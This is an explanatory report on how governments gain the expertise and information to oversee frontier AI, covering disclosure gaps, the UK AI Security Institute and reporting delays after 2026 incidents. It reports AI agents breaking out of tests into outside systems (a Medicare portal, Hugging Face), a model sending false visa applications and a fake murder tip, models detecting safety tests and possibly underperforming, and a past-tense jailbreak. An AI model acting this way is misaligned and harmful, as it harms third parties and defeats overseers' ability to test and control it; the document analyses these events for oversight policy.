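# How governments build the expertise and information to oversee frontier AI

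## Why regulators know less than AI developers

Government oversight of frontier AI means finding out what the most capable AI systems can do, judging how dangerous those capabilities are, and acting on that judgment. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and summarise a contract. The company that trains a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is its developer, or "provider" in EU law.

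AI developers know far more about their models than governments do, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists some of what developers know: which data they used for training, what safety problems they found during development, and how the model performed on their own tests. Companies keep much of this information to themselves. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild a model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

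Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to establish than most facts about the model. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, for example 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take roughly 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days. Developers therefore don't cross it by accident, and they can calculate before training starts whether a planned run will exceed it. Legislators use training compute as a proxy for danger because danger itself is much harder to forecast. But the proxy is getting weaker. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now also improve models by using more computation when the models answer, which a threshold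 on training compute does not count.

### Why a developer may keep bad news to itself

Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, treats all regulation as an agency problem, in which the people being regulated know much more about what is going on than the people overseeing them. Economists divide this problem into hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information concerns the product, such as whether a model can break into a company's network. Hidden action concerns the developer's conduct, such as how carefully it tested the model. A regulator who reads that testers found no dangerous capability can't tell from that statement whether two people spent an afternoon looking or twenty people spent a month, or whether they stopped at the first reassuring result.

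AI companies have ordinary commercial incentives to withhold information from regulators. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad model would fall on people who never bought it. Candour likewise hurts the company and mainly benefits others. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, accept that models and test methods are valuable trade secrets, and that whatever a company gives a regulator may reach competitors through a security breach or a public-records law.

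The textbook reply is that developers should end up disclosing what they know, because regulators can draw conclusions from silence. Suppose five developers have models with danger scores of one (the safest) through five, and each knows and can prove its own score. A regulator who assumes that silent firms are average gives each of them a three. The firms with a one and a two look safer if they publish, so they do, and the average among the silent firms rises to four. The firm with a three then publishes, followed by the firm with a four, and the regulator can infer that the remaining firm has a five.

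A regulator can infer a bad score from an AI developer's silence only if it knows that the developer has a score. Developers can choose not to run the test, and outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer found something bad or never looked. A developer that must publish whatever it finds also has a reason not to look very hard. A duty to disclose results, but not how the developer got them, may therefore lead to less thorough testing.

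### One test report and three gaps

Regulators' lack of knowledge consists of several problems that need different remedies. A hypothetical example shows the differences. Before releasing a model, a developer sends a regulator a short report on a test it ran. The model attempted 40 tasks, each requiring it to break into a mock company network, and completed 4. The developer concludes that the model would be of little use to attackers.

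**The disclosure gap.** The developer also ran the tasks on a version of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests. That version, which the developer's own engineers use every day, completed 14 of them. The developer left this result out. Because the developer already has the missing information, the remedy is to require developers to disclose it and to penalize omissions.

Kwon and Casper describe companies using "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. They argue that the disclosure gap is widest for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Outsiders can learn about a public model even if its developer discloses little, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but an internal model gets none of this outside scrutiny. A regulator may also need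 to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to show that the system falls under its jurisdiction, yet have no power to demand those facts until it has shown jurisdiction. In the extreme case, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew that it existed. One proposed solution is a registry, an official database in which developers must enter specified facts about themselves or their models.

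**The expertise gap.** The report's appendix mentions that the model got one attempt at each task. An official who has never run such a test may overlook that line, but a specialist would see that it matters, because an attacker can try again. If the model has an independent 10% chance of solving each task on every try, its chance of solving a given task at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so it would solve about 26 of the 40 tasks. If instead it always solves the same 4 tasks and never the other 36, it would still solve only 4 after ten tries. A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish between these two cases. The developer disclosed enough for the regulator to spot the problem, but the regulator had nobody who knew to ask for repeated runs.

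Banking offers a rough precedent. The Basel II rules on bank capital required large banks to disclose their internal risk models, but according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), supervisors lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences showed in the 2008 crisis. The two works cited there date from 2002 and 2007, so they can support the point about supervisors, which is the one that matters here, but can hardly show how much of the crisis followed from it. Kwon and Casper expect the same pattern in AI, where California and New York ask for summaries of internal risk assessments and leave officials to take the company's description at face value.

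The gap may also grow by itself, because regulated firms already use tools that agencies cannot match. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) extends this point to advanced AI. Firms are willing to share their expertise, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that it comes mixed with self-interest. Relying on it can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

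**The science gap.** Suppose the regulator does ask, and the repeated runs come back at 26 of 40. Neither the regulator nor the developer would know how much that ability would help a real criminal against a defended network. Howell says of AI generally that insiders are still learning what their own technology can do. A duty to disclose can't produce an answer that nobody has, so the remedy is research into testing itself.

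Bengio and colleagues describe two studies that illustrate how immature that research is. In one, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks (standardised tests). In the other, putting a harmful request into the past tense could get round a model's safety training. Computer scientists cannot yet give a robust figure for how often an AI model will fail, although other safety-critical industries can often do this for their systems.

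When a developer says that nobody knows the answer to a question, regulators can find it hard to tell whether that is true or whether the developer has results it hasn't disclosed. It takes an expert to guess which, so governments need some expertise even to decide what a disclosure law should require.

### The 2021 case for governments doing their own measuring

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued early on for building that expertise inside the state in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Governments at the time learned about AI largely by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too ad hoc and too slow. They compared AI with inflation and road traffic, which governments routinely measure. They proposed that governments first measure AI, by gathering information that reduces uncertainty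 about it, and then monitor it, by repeating the measurements to detect changes.

Whittlestone and Clark's best example of measurement came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published tests of more than a hundred face-recognition systems in 2019 and found that performance differed markedly between demographic groups. They wanted governments to produce such results continuously, rather than through occasional audits, because companies keep updating their systems after release. They also wanted governments to track AI research through publication counts, benchmark scores and the inputs to AI progress. Of these inputs, compute mattered most for early warning. They argued that the amount of computation used to develop a language model is directly related to its potential for benefit and harm, so a government that monitors who is using a lot of it may learn early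 who is about to build something powerful.

Whittlestone and Clark allowed for contractors, such as universities or consultancies, but wanted government to set the objectives of the measurement work and keep the core data and tools. In-house work would stay closer to the decisions it was supposed to inform. It would also leave the state with reusable equipment, less dependence on outsiders, and staff who understand the technology and can advise other departments. That expertise, though a side benefit, may be worth more than the measurements. They thought a measurement body would most likely fail by producing numbers no policymaker needs, so they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a department that had asked for the result.

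They also predicted "some version of" three outcomes if governments did nothing. Companies would deploy harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to deal with; information asymmetries would widen until unwelcome surprises led to hurried lawmaking; and private money would fund measurement schemes that served commercial interests. These predictions are hard to judge fairly because the wording is loose and governments did act, with Britain setting up a testing institute in 2023. There is at least some evidence on information asymmetries. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, which puts outside researchers further behind.

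The 2021 proposal would not have given governments this internal information. Whittlestone and Clark say in a footnote that governments would analyse what is commercially available, with no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer has. In the case of the invented test report, a government following their plan might well have staff who noticed the single attempts and could test the released model themselves, but it would never learn about the 14 tasks that the internal version completed. Their plan addresses the expertise gap and, through the research it would fund, part of the science gap.

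### Does disclosure stop working as models improve?

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), Rost argues that disclosure helps only overseers who can evaluate what they receive, and that it becomes less useful as AI systems' capabilities outgrow those of the people checking them. Disclosure ends an ordinary information asymmetry, but he expects that overseers will at some point have the facts and still not understand them. He rated five existing arrangements for governing AI, plus nuclear inspection as a possible model, and identified six kinds of opacity from them.

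| Kind of opacity | Rost's example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary: the owner keeps an understandable system secret | Sentencing software in US courts | Yes |
| Complexity: there is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration | Partly |
| Regulatory: standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into engineering rules | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
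| Epistemic: inspectors have nothing physical to count | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial: the model detects a test and behaves differently | The UK AI Security Institute's tests | No |
| Self-referential: the company sets the rules and marks its own work | Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies | No |

The self-referential row certainly describes systems that exist, but it has little to do with their capability. Companies assess their own work where no law assigns that job to anyone else, and a legislature could change that for a weak model or a strong one. Rost concedes that the voluntary nature of the commitments explains their failures at least as well as the power of the models does.

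The epistemic row also describes a present problem. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges, whereas a test of an AI model can show that the model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. This limit applies to mediocre models too, so it belongs with the science gap.

The adversarial row is the strongest part of the argument, and it is partly established. Rost, citing a think-tank report, says that frontier models detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model that detects a test does not necessarily hide its capabilities during it. The evidence for deliberate underperformance comes from experiments, and Bengio and colleagues caution that related behaviour seen in experiments may not occur in real use. Disclosure also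 seems useful here, although the argument treats it as useless. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* proposes, among other remedies, limiting what a model learns about evaluations during training, and a regulator can hardly check that unless the developer discloses the training data.

Rost's remaining argument is a prediction that AI systems will keep advancing while overseers' abilities stay roughly the same. The six cases provide no evidence for or against this, and overseers can hire people and use AI tools of their own. Rost writes that an evaluator with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and all its training logs may still be unable to say what the model will do. This is already true, but it applies to the developer's own staff too, because researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Checking whether a task was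 done can also be far easier than doing it. To find out whether a model broke into the mock network, a tester only has to see whether it fetched the hidden file. Rost accepts that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works internally.

Rost's ratings are also inconclusive. He scored each arrangement on six criteria from political theory, including legitimacy and accountability, and counted those on which it was strained or failing. Excluding the nuclear comparison, the counts from the least capable AI to the most are 3 for sentencing software, 1 for medical devices, 3 for the AI Act, 4 for the UK institute and 6 for the voluntary commitments. The medical regulator does best even though it oversees more complex technology than the courts do, and it has statutory powers and decades of practice. Without the voluntary commitments, there is barely a trend. Rost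 acknowledges this and presents the whole pattern as a hypothesis based on one person's ratings. On this evidence, his argument is a good reason to fund research on testing, but not to give up on disclosure.

### What a government needs

Technical capacity is a government's ability to obtain, check and act on technical facts. It has four parts: staff, computing power, access to models, and legal authority. Checking the invented report takes all four. The regulator needs authority to demand the result that the developer left out, staff who notice the single attempts, access to the model to run the tasks again, and enough computing power for 400 runs, since each of the 40 tasks needs ten tries. If one part is missing, the others lose much of their value. A regulator without authority sees only what the developer chooses to show it, even if its staff are good, and one without staff can demand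 reports but has nobody to judge them.

AI testers are already short of money and time. Computing costs have soared, and some testers say they get far less time with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Many governments are at an earlier stage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and credited 11 with reasonably stable arrangements for safety research and risk modelling, and 5 with arrangements for risk mitigation and control over deployment.

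Three public bodies have very different amounts of the four parts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before release but depends on developers for access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute and since autumn 2026 officially CAISSI, is the American government's testing centre and has expertise but no authority to compel developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models and has the legal powers to do so.

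## What governments learned of the 2026 AI agent break-ins, and when

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems while their developers were training or testing them. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, for example by searching websites and running code. The dates of these break-ins show how long governments went without knowing about them. For one Australian case, the delay can be calculated in days.

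On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, after a press report, Google confirmed that its Gemini models were responsible for breaches in May.

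The table also includes three smaller cases that became public in the autumn. It does not count publication as notice to a government. A blank cell means the date has not been established, so the developer may still have told a government where that column is blank.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer found it | Developer told the affected government | Made public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
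| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI later confirmed its agents' role |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Google's Gemini models | May | | | September | Press report, then Google's confirmation |
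| Anthropic model, false US visa applications | May and August | Late September | By about 10 October | By about 10 October | Press reports and a report by Anthropic |
| Anthropic model, false murder tip to Philadelphia police | | Late September | More than two months after the tip | By about 10 October | Press reports |
| OpenAI agent, New South Wales government | Week before 6 October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | OpenAI described it to a parliamentary hearing |

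On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called the Hugging Face attack the first documented case of an agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. The Gemini and Medicare break-ins and the earliest of Anthropic's had already happened by then, but the public did not know about any of them. The list is probably still far from complete, because OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

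### Late discovery and late reporting

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about the break-in on 10 September, 83 days after the agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Counting 84 days mixes the American date of the break-in, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email.

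OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. So for up to 54 of the 83 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done (a discovery delay), and for at least 29 it knew but had not told Australia (a reporting delay).

A legal duty to report can shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. If Australian law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovering the break-in, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. Such a duty might even delay discovery by discouraging developers from looking for break-ins.

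The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to review old training incidents, and that review uncovered the Medicare break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Hugging Face had gone public four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Services Australia had noticed nothing in June, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without his company's email. Australia therefore learned of the break-in because Hugging Face, an American company, had spotted a different attack, and because OpenAI then chose to search its records and report what it found.

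Monitoring shortens the delay before a break-in is discovered. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and that this let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, reported by OpenAI itself, from a week when the company had every reason to be quick. Searching old records is slower and expensive. OpenAI is searching around 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025, using about 7,000 specialised chips at more than $500,000 a day. A month at that rate costs over $15 million, which a large developer can afford but a small one may not be able to.

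### Nine more days inside the government

The delay continued after OpenAI sent its email. The message, which described a "security vulnerability", went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's security team opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and had confirmed the flaw by 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived, 92 days after the break-in. The email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

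Services Australia's staff seem to have competently handled what they took to be the problem, a possible security flaw in a website. But according to the email, an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it. Assessing what that implied about the model was the job of the AI Safety Institute, which didn't yet know about it. A reporting duty would help here only if it named the office that must receive the report and that office had someone who could recognise the report's significance.

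### OpenAI's account at the hearing

Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on AI in Sydney on 6 October and began with an apology. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had earlier attributed the delay between finding the break-in and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon gave the committee much the same reason, and added that staff had seen the matter as technical and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He said the company had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

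This explains the choice of inbox better than it explains the 29-day delay. OpenAI could have written in August that its model had got into a server and that the company was still checking what the model had accessed. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, 20 days after the security team had recorded the incident, and that the subject did not come up. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the break-in by then.

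OpenAI and the government more or less agree on the harm done. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor. However, OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it not public, in at least five federal and state government websites.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar break-in at an Australian government website. The committee could question him but had no way to check his answer. On 12 October it wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*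 (2026).

### Did any law require the companies to tell?

OpenAI apparently had no duty to notify the Australian government in the Medicare case, although its delay in doing so looked bad. Kwon spoke of the company's "voluntary actions" and said he would welcome a mandatory rule because it would set clear expectations. The government has since promised to create a duty to notify it of AI incidents, which suggests that none existed at the time.

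Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and Marles said in September that the break-in raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. But the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation, on the ground that it had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. His home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", which suggests that the difficulty is proving what a person at the company knew or intended.

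It is less clear whether the law required companies to report the Hugging Face attack or the Anthropic and Google break-ins. The US government was still asking in October whether to require notice, so a general federal duty probably didn't cover any of them. Some state laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but whether they applied depends on how each law defines an incident. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. This evidence doesn't establish whether the three companies met or broke any reporting duty.

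### Australia's planned duty

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate for a new AI safety regulator, which could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report incidents "rapidly" or refuse independent evaluation of their models. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of both break-ins by agents and misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

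*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists what the announcement left undecided, including which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as an incident and how fast "rapidly" is. The definition of an incident may matter most. If the law covers only confirmed break-ins, a developer can investigate for a month, as OpenAI did, before the reporting period begins. If it covers every suspicion, officials will receive a great many insignificant reports, and the Medicare email shows how easily an important message can sit in a busy inbox.

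The parliamentary committee's final report made 46 recommendations, including active risk monitoring, clear reporting deadlines, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Of these, monitoring and access could shorten the time it takes to discover a break-in. The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it was obliged to tell certain authorities, while leaving them free to investigate independently. Companies would then risk less by being candid. But regulators would have to build their own case from facts recorded mostly in the company's logs, so the protection is safer if there are evaluators inside the company.

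None of this is law yet, and the government expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in 2027. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan provides for the people who would test the models and investigate the incidents. The question is fair, though his society represents technology workers and so has an interest in the answer.

### Should notice be compulsory in the United States?

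On 4 October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the task force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and recommend better responses, including ones that use the government's existing powers. According to press accounts cited by the Hindustan Times, its charter also proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their models' safeguards.

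Within a week, the Force was speaking as if the question were settled. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had sent false visa applications to the State Department and a made-up murder tip to the Philadelphia police. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the Force replied that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage were not optional. The Force named no penalty for late reports, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it gave no means of monitoring compliance.

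TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, which dates the statement to 10 October, goes too far in treating it as the end of voluntary reporting. A task force does not create a legal duty by announcing one, and Clayton was still considering mandatory reporting on 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

TRT Haber also writes that Anthropic concealed the Philadelphia incident for more than two months before telling the police. But according to RMF24, citing Axios, the company found these incidents only in late September. If that is right, nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for most of that time. The model also submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, so the first went unnoticed for roughly four months. The State Department seems to have heard within about three weeks of Anthropic's discovery.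 An order to report immediately would have shortened the delay by only those last few weeks.

The Force has 120 days to report to the president, so its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027 if the count runs from its founding. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objects that Congress has not authorised the initiative. Her objection matters for compulsory notice because, without a new law, the Force would have to find an existing power that lets the government demand such reports and punish companies that don't send them.

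## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring researchers into government

The British government began hiring its own AI testers in 2023, three years before the agent break-ins. That April it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model) with an initial £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Its leader, Hogarth, was a technology investor who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was calling itself a "startup inside government", Computer Weekly reported.

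Rishi Sunak (2023), then prime minister, argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that only developers were testing the safety of AI, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, but said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Of the four parts of technical capacity, Britain paid for staff and computing power and negotiated for access to models, but it did not establish the fourth, legal authority.

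Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, gave the institute its present name on 14 February 2025. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would now focus on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has therefore given up the kind of work in Whittlestone and Clark's best example of government measurement, a test of whether face-recognition systems worked equally well for different demographic groups.

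In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle replied that the institute's staff are scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as bias. This answer is incomplete, since scientists can measure error rates for each group and leave politicians to decide which differences are unfair. Kyle was more convincing when he said that the institute would keep studying how AI could undermine human control. The institute's best-known test of September 2026 was about a model exceeding its instructions, with no human criminal involved.

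### Hiring at about twice the usual pay

The Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Pay in the field had risen sharply, and AI companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn.

Recruitment law was another obstacle. The civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which takes time, but the people the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution. The Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, may by law exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. The institute approached the Commission in 2024, and the two piloted "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people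 into a type of post approved in advance, on conditions that included technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored compliance, raised the number of exemptions once it was satisfied, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

To pay more than civil-service scales allow, the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary salary. The full scale below comes from a 2025 advertisement, Jobijoba's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement, *Cyber Security Researcher*, lists the same figures for levels 4 to 6.

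| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–39,280 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–52,505 | £85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–59,195 | £105,000–115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–66,230 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance brings the total to between 1.8 and 2.2 times the base salary. The department also pays £24,624 a year into the pension of someone on £85,000, or 29% of salary, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advertisement.

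The institute also widened the pool of candidates. It tells applicants that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while other posts follow the usual nationality rules. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco. It offered researchers substantial computing power too. Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the taskforce had helped to establish Isambard-AI, a public computing facility for AI research at the University of Bristol.

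The hiring method worked, at least by headcount. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* gave a figure of more than 30 by May, and the institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously led a team at Google DeepMind; its research director, Chris Summerfield, came from Oxford; and Jade Leung, its vice-chair since September 2026, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

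The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature from May 2026, puts the institute's whole workforce at roughly 100. That is probably too low, because the institute also employs policy and operations staff. The feature puts the institute's funding at £360 million (about $480 million), which must cover several years. Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That would put the British budget at about $80 million (£60 million) a year.

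The hiring method itself encourages turnover among researchers, since the Commission describes these exemptions as a way to obtain specialist skills "for a fixed period". Pay is also still below what industry offers. The institute appears to see retention as a problem. In July 2026 it advertised for a Pay and Reward Lead, whose job would include making progress on senior pay and technical allowances, and listed experience of staff retention as desirable. Its defenders reply that the work attracts people whom the salary would not. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, but one enthusiastic employee in a newspaper feature is weak evidence. The growth from 23 to more than 100 is better evidence, because it means that far more people have joined than left, though it doesn't show whether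 the most experienced people are the ones leaving.

Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to join. Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he made any decision in office in expectation of the job. This risk applies at least as much to a tester whose next employer may well be one of four or five companies that the institute tests.

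### What developers let the institute see

The institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. OpenAI gave it helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent to test, and let the testers read the step-by-step reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for safety, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made fixes in response. The result that the developer left out of the invented test report came from a helpful-only version, so testers with this kind of access could find such a result themselves.

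The institute took time to get access to models before their release. At his AI summit in November 2023, Sunak announced that governments and leading companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Politico reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs then asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of the agreement. It is debatable whether any developer had breached it, because the commitment to "work together" left open which models a company must hand over and how long before release.

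Access has improved since then, but unevenly. Google DeepMind, the one company that had cooperated in 2024, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving the institute access, though it shared the model later. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* describes the letter of protest that this prompted. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to the minister Kanishka Narayan's statement to parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was too good at finding security flaws, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

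Outsiders can't calculate what share of new frontier models the institute tests before release, a figure that would help show whether voluntary access works. When a parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given early access to their latest models, Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament has also had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request, and that the date then offered fell in a recess.

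The institute has also published few detailed results. By January 2026 it had released detailed evaluations of just two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Its first trends report covered more than 30 models but gave only aggregated results, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes, so readers could learn that safeguards were generally weak but not whose were weakest. During 2026 the institute published more about named models, including some findings that embarrassed their developers, so the agreements evidently allow such publication at least some of the time.

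The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* warns that a developer could submit one model for testing and then build a different one into its products. This matters a lot for tests of safeguards, because a developer can change the safeguards the day after testing ends, and under a voluntary agreement the AI Security Institute depends on the developer to send the final version. Tests of raw capability are little affected, because the AI Security Institute wants the safeguards off for those anyway.

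### Three tests in 2026

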